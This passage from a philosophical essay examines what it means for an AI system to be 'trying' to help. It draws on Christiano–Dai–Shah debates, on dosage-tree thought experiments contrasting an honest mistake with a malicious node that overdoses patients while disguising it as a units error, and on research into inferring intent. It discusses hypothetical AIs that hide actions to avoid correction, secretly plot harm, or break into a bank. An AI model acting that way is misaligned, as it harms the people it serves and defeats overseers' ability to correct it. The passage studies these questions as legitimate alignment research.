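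The limit can be partly tested. Christiano estimates that one person writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people about two million. With a little effort to choose promising questions, they might find attacks ten to a thousand times as often as by random sampling. He therefore thinks a team could check whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He would feel "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ questions containing no attack and "pretty unsafe" with a number like 10³⁰, which is about 100 bits. He did not know where in that range attacks would start to appear.

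This measure would help less with Dai's oracle. In Christiano's setting the dangerous message comes from outside, so the developers can screen what comes in. In Dai's, the imitation itself writes the dangerous question in most timelines, perhaps while working on an ordinary request, so screening requests would not stop it. The developers would have to screen the messages between the parts, and to do that they would need to know which questions are unsafe for the oracle. Dai's imaginary safety researchers supply that knowledge.

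### One aim or several

According to Christiano, it makes sense to talk about the one thing a system of many agents is trying to do if the system is coherent, but an incoherent system may be trying to do lots of things, and the idea of a single aim may not make sense. His example of a coherent system was a group of agents that has reached a Pareto efficient compromise, in which no member could do better by its own standards without another doing worse.

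There is a mathematical reason why such a compromise looks like a single aim. Suppose that the members have utility functions u₁ to uₙ, agree about the probabilities of events, and can choose between plans by lottery. Then any Pareto efficient plan is also a plan that maximises

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

for some set of weights, none of them negative. If the group keeps the same weights from one decision to the next, an observer can predict it as one agent that wants that sum.

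A group can easily fall short of this without any ill will. Suppose one copy of a helpful person books a client's flights and another looks after the client's health. The first picks a night flight to save £200. The second sees that the client will arrive exhausted and adds a day in a hotel for £300. A daytime flight would have left the client just as rested and £100 better off. The actual plan is therefore not the best one under any weighting that gives money some importance, even though both copies meant well and did their jobs.

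Christiano said he tries to use "benign" instead of "aligned" for systems that may be incoherent. He admitted that the definition in his essay was a bit sloppy here, because he usually had in mind roughly coherent AI systems and assumed that an incoherent one would have some malign parts. He proposed a more careful version, which calls A aligned when every one of its aims is something H wants, but he did not think that was great either.

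The revised definition settles the oracle case. Once the oracle starts optimising for something bad, the combined system is trying to do at least one thing that H does not want, so it is unaligned, and nobody has to identify its one true aim. But a window has no aims, so it would trivially count as aligned. The revision in effect makes "aligned" mean "benign" again, and no longer requires the system to be trying to help.

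After reading this, Shah said he approximately agreed with Christiano and should not have made a general claim about systems of several agents. The particular system Dai described did not have a single thing it was trying to do, so one can say it is not aligned without being able to say what it is trying to do. Shah suggested that HCH may be one of the few coherent systems of several agents, though he only found this plausible and did not know whether he believed it.

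It is somewhat plausible because every node in HCH is the same person, so the tree has no rival interests to reconcile. But the copies who handled the client's travel were also the same person, and they worked against each other because they were answering different questions and did not see each other's work. Almost every node in HCH is in that position.

### Asking for the user's utility function

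Dai answered Shah with a counterexample. The top node of HCH wants to help the user but does not properly understand how to keep the user in control. Because of this incompetence, it first asks for a good approximation of the user's utility function, then asks which action would maximise expected utility according to that function. To reinforce the point that this was incoherent, Dai added that the lower nodes might, through further incompetence, work on conflicting subgoals.

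The example closely follows one from Christiano's *Universality and security amplification*, in which a team of well-meaning copies does harm after asking two innocent questions. Dai had discussed that example with him at length, and Christiano had explained what was wrong with the second question. The node should ask what to do given its best guess about the user's values, rather than which behaviour is best according to those values. These two wordings differ in how they treat the chance to learn more.

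Suppose the tree assigns an 80% probability to a client wanting to sell a house and 20% to the client wanting to keep it. The right choice is worth 10 to the client and the wrong one −10, and telephoning first to ask reduces that value by 1. Selling at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average, while asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9. A node that is trying to help the client will therefore telephone. Now suppose a lower node receives only the approximation "the client wants to sell". By that standard, selling at once scores 10 and telephoning first scores 9, so the lower node sells. If the client might object, the approximation also gives it a reason to finish the sale before the client hears of it.

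Dai had assumed that any sensible description of the client's values would include the uncertainty, since leaving it out seemed too obvious a mistake. Christiano replied that the description must also record that these are supposed to be *the client's* values. The house example supports him. If the lower node takes the 80–20 mixture as its fixed standard of what is good, the client's answer on the telephone is no longer evidence about anything in that standard. Selling then scores 6 whatever the client says, while telephoning first scores 5. The lower node therefore has no reason to ask, even though it knows that the client may want to keep the house.

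In these terms, the *de dicto* clause in Christiano's definition does not carry over when the top node delegates. The top node acts under the description "what the client wants", but it turns that description into a formula and passes the formula down. The lower nodes then act under the description "what maximises this formula". They are diligent and honest, but only the top node is still trying to do what the client wants, and it believes it has already arranged this.

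The tree could be called incoherent, because the top node aims to help while the branches below it aim to maximise the formula, and these aims conflict as soon as the client objects. It could also be called perfectly coherent, because everything it does now serves the formula. Dai's addition about conflicting subgoals suggests that he saw the second possibility. The choice makes little difference to the user, because the tree either has no single aim for the safety argument to rely on or has the wrong one.

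Coherence is therefore at best a condition for having one aim, and it does not make that aim good. Christiano could accept this, since he agreed that good members do not guarantee a good group. In an earlier discussion, Dai asked him why the AI should be called unaligned and H aligned if H would make the same mistake after working alone for long enough. Christiano answered that a long computation can be unaligned even if the person carrying it out is aligned, for the same reason that a group can. A person who faithfully follows a bad procedure for a thousand years is in the same position as the tree.

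His remedy is for every node to carry concern for the user along with the question. A node should ask for the fastest way to make the user toast that keeps the user in control, or for the method together with its drawbacks, rather than just for the fastest way. If a node finds itself planning to stop a meddlesome human from interfering, it should notice that this step is bad. Christiano thought this approach looked doable but was not sure. It would probably take a bigger tree to reach the same performance.

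### Where an honest misunderstanding ends

The house sale goes wrong because a slightly mistaken idea of what the client wants is used badly. In the earlier discussion, parts of which led Christiano to write his essay, Dai also asked how large such a mistake can be before the word "trying" stops applying. Under the *de dicto* clause, an AI can be mistaken about what its user wants and still be trying to do what the user wants. Suppose that an AI infers its user's wishes with a hand-written algorithm that generally works well but misses the user's objection to "mindcrime", which means running simulations so detailed that the simulated people suffer. Christiano would apparently call this AI aligned. But errors of this kind vary continuously and in many dimensions, and Dai thought there must be some type or severity of error beyond which nobody would say that the AI was trying to do what its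 user wanted, though he did not know where that point was.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of alignment, later raised the same problem with Shah. She asked where the line falls between an AI that is wrong about what the user wants and one that is optimising for something completely unrelated. She described an agent whose world model contains a symbol for the user's true reward, and which always maximises the expected value of whatever that symbol stands for. By definition, the agent is trying to do what the user wants, and everything terrible it does is an innocent mistake. Kosoy said such an agent "can be anything at all" unless its builders add specific assumptions about how the user's behaviour relates to the true reward.

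Dai tried to replace the line with a scale. An AI would be X% aligned if, given infinite computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value physically possible in the universe. Christiano objected that infinite computing power removes most of the difficulties that matter in practice, including an AI's imperfect understanding of the people it serves. He suggested calling this kind of property "asymptotic alignment", which an AI would have if it made optimal decisions by the operator's preferences when given infinite computation and perfect information about the operator. Knowing that an AI had this property would be of little use in predicting how it behaves with the computing power and information it actually has. Christiano had no alternative formal definition. He pointed out that nobody will build an AI that knows every relevant fact about its user, so everyone who talks of aligned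 AI is relying on some milder standard, and there may be no sharp boundary between success and failure.

In Christiano's examples, an AI that fails to notice that mindcrime is a problem makes a moral error but is still aligned. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is not, because it knows that its user does not want this, and "that's why it's trying to keep it secret". In another of Dai's cases, he asks his AI to make some money, and it breaks into his bank without leaving a trace, not knowing that this is against his morals. Christiano attributed this to a lack of competence. The case would be different if the AI had left no trace *because* it knew that a visible break-in would lead Dai to correct it.

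Both answers depend on whether the AI uses information about its user's wishes to serve the user or to avoid correction, not on the size of its error. An AI that is wrong about almost everything its user values could still be trying to help if it would change course when told, while one that is right about everything except one matter might not be, if it conceals what it does about that matter. This is also the best available reply to Kosoy's agent, because an agent that treats nothing the user says as evidence about the true reward is trying to please in name only. But responsiveness to correction also comes in degrees. An AI may accept correction about fruit but not about money, or accept it only when it is given twice and in writing. Christiano's examples replace a boundary on the size of the error with a boundary on responsiveness, which seems to me an improvement, though not the precise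 concept he was hoping for.

### The readings applied to the oracle

On the output reading, whether the combined system is trying to help depends only on the results of H's requests to it. In most timelines these requests end in disaster, so the system is not trying to help. It would be trying to help if H used it only for work that never led the imitation to ask an unsafe question. Christiano reaches the same verdict and also makes it depend on the situation. But suppose the oracle were replaced by an honest reference book, and a misprint in it led the imitation to cause the same disaster just as often. On the output reading, that system would not be trying to help either, while Christiano would say it meant well and made a mistake. The output reading is also incompatible with Shah's first verdict, in which he attributes the disaster to the incompetence of something that was trying to help.

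On the counterfactual reading, the result depends on which part of the system we vary and when. If the imitation had known that the question was dangerous, it would not have asked it, which gives Shah's first verdict. But once the oracle is at work, changing H's wishes would not change the goal it pursues, which gives Dai's verdict that the whole has stopped trying. Applied to the whole system over time, the reading gives the history that Dai put to Christiano, in which the system is aligned until the oracle starts on the unsafe question. Shah would probably be sympathetic to this, since he told Kosoy that alignment could depend on an agent's counterfactual behaviour in other situations, and agreed that it could not depend only on the action the agent chose in a single situation.

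The structural reading focuses on the split after the unsafe question, when the oracle selects answers for its own end while the imitation still works for H. This split supports Dai's claim that motivation has failed. It also explains Shah's second verdict, because a system whose two parts select for different ends has no single motivation. The reading agrees with Christiano as long as only active optimisation counts. If a dormant tendency in the oracle also counts, the system was never aligned, even when it was only answering safe questions and answering them well, a conclusion that none of the three speakers stated.

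| Verdict | Output reading | Counterfactual reading | Structural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah at first: a failure of competence | no | yes, for the imitation | yes, for the imitation |
| Dai: motivation fails once the oracle optimises for something bad | the verdict without the reason | yes, for the whole after the question | yes |
| Shah later: the whole has no single motivation | no | no, unless one compares the parts | yes |
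| Christiano: unaligned in situations where the human would ask | the verdict without the reason | yes | yes, if dormant tendencies do not count |

Dai's test with the safe questions divides the speakers in a similar way. Suppose the imitation receives a reliable list of them and keeps to it. On the output reading, the combined system is now trying to help, so the researchers who wrote the list have improved its alignment, as Dai thought. But the imitation already wanted to help before it had the list, so Shah can equally say that it has only become more competent. On the structural reading, no part of the system is now pursuing a bad end, but the oracle itself has not changed, and it will start pursuing one at the first unsafe question the researchers' checks miss. An operator who treats the list as a matter of competence and postpones it will run the system without it in the meantime.

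## Two trees that give the same answers

Dai's oracle is hard to judge partly because it and the imitation do different things at different times. The difference between a mistake and a malign failure is easier to see in two trees that give identical answers.

A group of hospitals uses a consultation tree to set doses of an antibiotic at 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A leaf reads the patient's weight from the record and converts it to kilograms if necessary, a second node works out the dose, and the top node writes the answer. The hospitals send 1,000 questions. In 990 of the records the weight is in kilograms, and the other ten come from a clinic that weighs its patients in pounds.

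In the mistaken tree, the leaf's conversion table lists a pound as equal to a kilogram. One of the ten patients weighs 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms, and should receive 140 milligrams. The leaf returns 154 kilograms, so the tree outputs a dose of 308 milligrams, enough to damage the patient's liver. The other nine patients receive overdoses in the same proportion.

In the malicious tree, the table is correct and the leaf reports 70 kilograms. But the node that calculates the dose wants to injure this clinic's patients. It multiplies their doses by 2.2 because an overdose of that size looks like a mistake with units. This tree also recommends 308 milligrams.

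Both trees are right 99% of the time, so on the output reading either both are trying to help or neither is, depending on the error rate we tolerate. If we require better than 99% accuracy, neither tree counts as trying to help, even though every node in the mistaken tree did its honest best.

More questions might tell the two trees apart. If another clinic sent a record in pounds, only the mistaken tree would get the dose wrong. But that depends on how the malicious node chooses its victims. If it targeted everyone whose record is in pounds, the two trees would give the same answer to every possible question. The hospitals would still need to replace the table in one tree and remove a node from the other, but they could not tell from the answers which tree needed which repair.

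### An aim read off from behaviour

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition of intent alignment that is in effect a formal version of the output reading. It relies on inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what score, or reward function, an agent's behaviour would maximise. An agent's "behavioral objective" is whatever it appears to be optimising for, or more formally, the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover.

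A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Hubinger calls an agent intent aligned if the best possible policy for its behavioral objective includes no actions that people judge bad or dangerous. He refers to the best policy, rather than the one the agent follows, because he wants to know how the agent would act if it never made mistakes. He treats how well the agent pursues its objective as a separate property, capability robustness.

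This seems to let the output reading judge Christiano's apple-buyer by an aim and set the error aside, but the aim still comes from behaviour alone. Two trees with the same policy therefore have the same behavioral objective, whatever method recovers it. If that objective is the right dose for everyone, both trees are intent aligned and the malicious node made ten mistakes. If it is the right dose for everyone except ten patients, neither tree is intent aligned, and the leaf with the bad table made no mistake in helping to poison them.

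One kind of ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is well known and fairly harmless. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even an expert who acts optimally reveals a reward function only up to a "potential", a term that depends on the situations the expert passes through and doesn't change which policy is best. The ambiguity between the dosage trees is worse, because the observer doesn't know whether the ten overdoses are optimal.

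### One policy, several aims

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what happens when the observer doesn't know how rational an agent is. They divide the agent into a reward function R, which encodes what it wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and contains all the agent's rationality, irrationality and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if

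p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward function. One example is the planner that outputs π regardless of the reward function it receives.

In the dosage case, suppose the trees choose only between the right dose and 2.2 times the right dose. Let R award a point for each answer the trees gave, which was the right dose for 990 patients and the overdose for ten. A rational planner for R produces π because it picks the higher-scoring answer. An anti-rational planner for −R also produces π, because it picks the lower-scoring answer and the minus sign reverses the scores. An indifferent planner produces π with a reward of zero for everything. The explanation that is true of the mistaken tree also fits π. In it, the reward favours the right dose for everyone, and the planner is rational except that it mistakes pounds for kilograms.

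| Planner | Reward favours | Status of the ten overdoses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, but takes pounds for kilograms | the right dose for all 1,000 | mistakes |
| Rational | the right dose for 990, an overdose for ten | intended |
| Anti-rational | an overdose for 990, the right dose for ten | failures, and so are the 990 right answers |
| Indifferent | nothing | neither mistakes nor intended |

The choice between these rows matters to anyone building a system to serve the inferred aim. A fully rational successor built to maximise the reward in the first row would treat every patient correctly. With the reward in the second row it would injure ten patients, and with the reward in the third it would injure 990.

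Armstrong and Mindermann's main result implies that the anti-rational tree is little more complex than the sensible one by the standard formal measure, even though most people would dismiss its story of a system that tries to poison 990 people and fails every time as absurdly complicated. The measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates an object. Any program that generates a fitting pair can generate π with one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. From π, another short instruction produces either the indifferent planner or the reward R that goes with a rational planner. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Turning a sensible pair into its anti-rational twin takes only two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the program's length in any reasonable programming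 language.

Simplicity doesn't favour mistake over malice either, because both explanations need one exception for records in pounds. The exception goes into the planner if the overdoses were mistakes and into the reward if they were intended, and it takes about as much code in either place.

The weaker part of Armstrong and Mindermann's case is their claim that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture this about human beings, whose biases a planner would have to specify in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. One critic objected that the same reasoning would undermine physics. A physicist explains the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, but could always replace them with an empty void and a law that this exact history then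 occurs. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature. The objection seems fair against the conjecture, but as Armstrong replied, it does not apply to the two minus signs, which are enough to leave the observer unsure whether an agent wants something or its opposite.

Every row of the table predicts the same 1,000 answers, so the choice of row doesn't matter for prediction. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes the purpose of Dennett's intentional stance, which is prediction, from the purpose of satisfying an agent's preferences. Explanations that predict equally well can differ completely in what they imply someone should do to satisfy those preferences.

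More observation would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. The observer needs what they call a normative assumption, a prior belief about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make such assumptions about animals without noticing. We are fairly sure a dog wants food, so we can infer what it believes from what it does near an unattended plate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, which leaves any attribution of intent "very underdetermined".

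Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how an observer can infer the reward of an agent that acts badly at first and improves. In one model of improvement, the agent's average shortfall against the best fixed policy goes to zero. In the other, the agent settles into choosing better actions with higher probability. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Assuming improvement might help us tell the two dosage trees apart if the hospitals sent back each patient's liver tests. We would expect an honest tree that can learn from the tests to stop giving overdoses, while the malicious node would have no reason to stop. But the mistaken tree may have no way to revise its table, and the malicious node may stop for a while to avoid suspicion.

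### A machine that looks up its answers

Philosophers knew a version of this problem long before anyone described it in terms of planners and rewards. In the 1950s Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach argued against behaviourism, the view that mental states are dispositions to behave. They argued that the behaviour a desire produces depends on what the person believes. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will not reach for it if they think it is a tube of axle grease. The same disposition can therefore come from different combinations of belief and desire, as the trees' overdoses do.

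In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block accepts that argument as it applies to belief and desire. His own target is behaviourism about intelligence, which he thought could still answer the standard objections. A person can pretend to be in pain without being in pain, but it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. The behaviourist can then say that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be".

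Block replies by describing a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence. English has a finite number of words, so two people could type only finitely many conversations in an hour. A large team of programmers writes down every one in which one party's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can keep this up for an hour whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows is its programmers'.

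The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses a rough figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. A behaviourist who adds that an intelligent system must avoid such an explosion of cases concedes that intelligence depends on how the system works inside. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this.

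A defender of the output reading can partly set this dispute aside if helpful outputs are only a practical test for trying, because a practical test need not handle an impossible machine. But engineers could build both dosage trees in an afternoon, and a look-up table is feasible for a narrow task. The hospitals could replace the tree with a printed booklet of the 1,000 answers. Using the booklet would injure ten patients, yet the booklet would not be trying to do anything, whichever tree had supplied the answers.

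Block's argument also limits what we can learn by asking more hypothetical questions. His machine matches a person on every question a judge asked or might have asked. A counterfactual reading that varies only the inputs therefore cannot distinguish the machine from the person, or the mistaken tree from a malicious tree that targets all records in pounds.

This matters for distillation because the two trees supply identical training data. Engineers who start with the same untrained network and use the same procedure will get the same model from either tree. That model cannot have inherited an innocent mistake from one and malice from the other, so an operator who found out which tree it was distilled from would learn nothing about what it is trying to do.

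### Would the tree have answered otherwise?

The natural repair is to ask about the agent's reasons. Under the philosopher Antony Duff's definition of intention in law, a person acts with the intention of bringing something about if they want it, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers how this applies to learning agents, and notes that "belief" may be a stretch for an agent with no model of its world. There is no agreed formal definition of intention, and a standard textbook on multiagent systems calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell", as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes.

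Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner made one of the more influential attempts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. They give the agent a causal model of the world, probabilities, and a utility for each way things could turn out. An agent that does *a* intends to affect an outcome O if there is some alternative *b* such that

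expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of *b* with O held as *a* would have left it.

Once the outcome is secure, the agent has no further reason to prefer *a*. If the agent had several reasons, O may be part of a larger set of outcomes that passes the test, provided that no smaller set passes.

In the malicious tree, suppose the patient's liver damage is worth 10 to the node that works out the dose, and a false answer subtracts 1 because somebody might find out. A false answer is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 and an honest one is worth 0, so the node lies. Now suppose an earlier treatment has made the same liver damage certain at any dose. A false answer is still worth 9, but an honest one is now worth 10. The node would give the right dose in this second case, so it intended the damage in the first.

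In the mistaken tree, curing the infection is worth 10. The tree has the patient's weight as 154 kilograms, so it scores 308 milligrams at the full 10 and 140 milligrams at, say, 4. If we make the liver damage certain for both doses, both scores fall equally and 308 milligrams still ranks higher, so the tree did not intend the damage. If we instead make the cure certain, both doses are worth 10 and the tree no longer ranks 308 milligrams higher, so it did intend to cure the patient.

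A different intervention supports the opposite conclusion. If the hospitals install a correct conversion table, the mistaken tree gives the right dose, but the malicious tree's answers don't change.

| Change | Mistaken tree's dose | Malicious tree's dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 308 mg | 308 mg |
| Liver damage certain at any dose | 308 mg | 140 mg |
| Correct table installed | 140 mg | 308 mg |

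So the counterfactual reading can distinguish two trees that give the same answers, which the output reading cannot do, provided it considers changes to the tree's goals and information as well as to the questions. The operator also learns what to repair. This seems to me the best case for a functional account of trying, because it distinguishes mistake from malice without appealing to what goes on in a mind.

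Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined the definition and made it usable by an observer. One fault they found is that the last step of the older version makes the intended result the best one the agent considers possible. Their example is a program that recommends videos and gets its reward when the user watches. The program would get the most reward if the user fell asleep with the app running, but it cannot bring that about. On the older definition, the program intends the user to watch only in the case where the user falls asleep. Ward and colleagues instead count as intended the specific results that gave the agent its reason to act. They also prove that an agent can intentionally cause only outcomes it believes it can affect.

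Their second definition needs no access to the agent's beliefs or utilities. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They applied it to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of a trained agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, collected the coin and did not continue to the end.

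Ward and colleagues also tried the method on the language model GPT-4. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised them to chew the aspirin. This is evidence that its first answer was aimed at getting the user medical help. In another test, GPT-4 was told to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

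### What the test needs

The dosage example makes the interventions look easier than they are. The intervention has to make liver damage certain without changing anything else the tree cares about, but a real tree told of liver damage would probably lower the dose for good medical reasons. The mistaken tree would then change its answer too, and a careless observer would conclude that it had intended the damage.

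Ward and colleagues met this problem with GPT-4. It translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user mentioned C-4, in which case the test is wrong about what the model believed. Or it may have known all along, and the extra sentence shifted its balance between being helpful and being harmless. In that case, they think, the teaching may have been intentional. The first explanation attributes the refusal to a change in what GPT-4 believed and the second to a change in what it wanted, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity again.

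The test avoids that ambiguity only by assuming that the agent is quite rational. An anti-rational tree that hates to see patients injured would respond to every intervention exactly as the malicious tree does, because choosing the worst option for preventing injuries is the same as choosing the best option for causing them. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the agent's own intentions if the agent would choose the best policy under every intervention, and prefers its policy to an alternative only when it gains by doing so. This normative assumption is plausible for many systems, but the mistaken tree does not satisfy it, because 308 milligrams is a bad answer by the standard of curing patients in the world as it is. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for systems that make honest mistakes, which are the ones we wanted to tell apart from the malicious ones.

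For such systems the observer has to work with the agent's own causal model, and the choice of variables can determine what the agent counts as intending. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with a runaway trolley that will stop before killing five people only if it hits a man on a side track. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, they intend his death. In the dosage trees, the corresponding variable is the amount of the drug that reaches the patient. If a faulty pump had been certain to deliver 308 milligrams whatever the answer, neither tree would have had a reason to ask for 308. Both trees therefore intended the patient to receive 308 milligrams, but only the malicious one intended that amount as an injury.

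A full check is also impractical, because it covers every set of outcomes that might together have been the agent's reason. With a possible injury to each of 1,000 patients, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets, or about 10³⁰¹, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking them all is infeasible. An investigator with a particular suspicion, such as the clinic's ten patients, can check far fewer. But extrapolating from past answers also has limits. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived bounds on how well behavioural data can predict an agent in a new environment, assuming that a model of the world guides what it does. The dosage trees' thousand answers don't show which tree will improve when the table does, so an investigator has to change the table to find out.

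### Where to draw the boundary

As with Dai's oracle, the verdict depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The test finds no intention to harm in the malicious tree's leaf or its top node, but it finds one in the whole tree, whose answer changes once the injury is certain.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face a similar choice over blame. In their example, a fishery collapses because everyone overfishes. Each fisherman who expected the rest to overfish bears little blame, since his own restraint would have changed almost nothing. But the fishermen, considered as a single agent, could have saved the fishery and are almost wholly to blame. They think people judge groups in both ways, and they leave the question of how to divide group blame to further research.

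The boundary also extends in time. In a third tree, the forger, a node alters the conversion table before the first question arrives and then does its own work honestly. Installing a correct table fixes the ten errors, just as it does in the mistaken tree, and an investigator who stops there will report an innocent mistake. The investigator can tell the two trees apart only if the node alters the table again or if the investigator also tests the decision to alter it. Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy, and leave systems with several decisions to later work. If a saboteur outside the hospitals had printed the false table, the tree would be innocent, but a larger system that included the saboteur would not be.

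A fourth tree raises a different problem. One of its nodes knows that ten records are in pounds and that the patients will suffer liver damage, but it skips the conversion to save computing time. Making the damage certain would not change its answer, so it did not intend the damage. Ward and colleagues give the equivalent case of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. They note that this captures only direct intent, and that a wider notion would include side effects the agent was almost certain of. Nothing in the fourth tree is optimising for something bad, so by Christiano's definitions its failure is a benign mistake. I doubt that "benign" is the right word from the patients' point of view, and the operator should not treat the failure as a gap in the tree's knowledge.

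Later authors have changed the test in different ways. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition, which it calls "behavioral rather than mentalistic", but applies it to the algorithm's design. In this version, an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. Nobody designed the malicious tree to injure patients, so by this test neither dosage tree intended any harm, and the distinction between them disappears again.

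*Re-Define Intent Alignment?* moves from the output reading to the structural one by suggesting that we replace Hubinger's behavioral objective with the mesa-objective, the aim of an optimiser that has formed within the trained system. The malicious tree doesn't count as trying to help under this reading, because one of its nodes searches for harmful doses that will escape notice. The mistaken tree contains no such search. But many systems, perhaps including people, have no aim represented so definitely inside them, and it would be odd to conclude that people never intend anything. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from either behaviour or internal states, since a probe of the internals depends on what the investigator takes those states to mean.

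That argument seems too strong for a tree whose nodes exchange messages in English, because an investigator could read the correct weight going into the malicious node and the false dose coming out. It is harder to dismiss after distillation, when there are no messages to read. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines both kinds of evidence, so that the investigator can compare an agent's behaviour with what the agent believes and not only with the facts. If a single agent mistook pounds for kilograms, its behaviour would still match its beliefs. To make the same comparison for the mistaken tree, the investigator must first decide what the tree believes. The leaf has a table that gives the patient's weight as 154 kilograms, the top node has seen neither the table nor the record, and the record correctly gives the weight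 in pounds.

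## Beliefs ascribed to any computation

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to a system and does not single out one as giving the system's real beliefs. He can accept both that the mistaken dosage tree believes the patient weighs 154 kilograms by one method and that it believes the patient weighs 154 pounds by another. He also does not want to claim that there is a unique answer to what a person "really" believes, since different methods would ascribe different beliefs to the same person.

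This is a deflationary account of a mental term by Christiano, who devised the amplification argument, so it is a natural place to look for a similar account of "trying". He wrote it for a practical reason: amplification can keep up with more capable systems only if a large enough team of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. Some kinds of reasoning may work well even though humans fundamentally cannot understand them, and a part that used them could know things that the tree as a whole did not. He calls the property he wants "ascription universality", an awkward name chosen partly to keep a simpler one free for a better definition.

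### Asking the tree and interpreting everything else

We find out what the tree believes by asking it. If someone asks whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) and it answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure", that is its belief. Christiano admits that this method would fail for a person who speaks only Spanish or who answers dishonestly. But he needs only a sufficient condition, and the tree's user can use a belief that the tree states when asked.

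Christiano allows many more methods for ascribing beliefs to an arbitrary computation C, which may not answer questions at all. We can treat C's outputs as answers in some code. We can also assume that C has an aim and work out what it would have to believe. For example, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, its moves may show that it believes a pawn is worth three tempi (the time it takes to make three moves). A third method is to look at how C's output depends on the facts. Suppose C outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number had been composite. Then C "knows" that 113,327 is prime. Christiano is unsure whether anyone can make this precise, because a prime number could not have been composite. We can also apply any of these methods to one part of C, or to C under particular conditions.

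None of this requires C to have a mind. One reader of the essay suggested that quicksort, a standard procedure for sorting a list, believes that 5 is less than 6. Another asked whether a program that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition. Christiano replied that he was "not assuming any fact of the matter" about a system's beliefs, so the only question is which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable.

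He has no exact definition of "reasonable", and calls this the biggest source of informality in the proposal. Roughly, the method must not do the "hard work" itself. A program that answers "yes" to every question will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but anyone who credits it with knowing the theorem has supplied the mathematics themselves.

In the chess example, the program's aim is only a working assumption. An observer could instead assume that the program is trying to look like a human player, and its moves would then show what it believes about how humans play. Christiano wants the tree to be better informed than C under either assumption, and under much crazier ones. So he does not need to settle what C is trying to do, which the answers of the two dosage trees did not settle either.

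### When one set of beliefs dominates another

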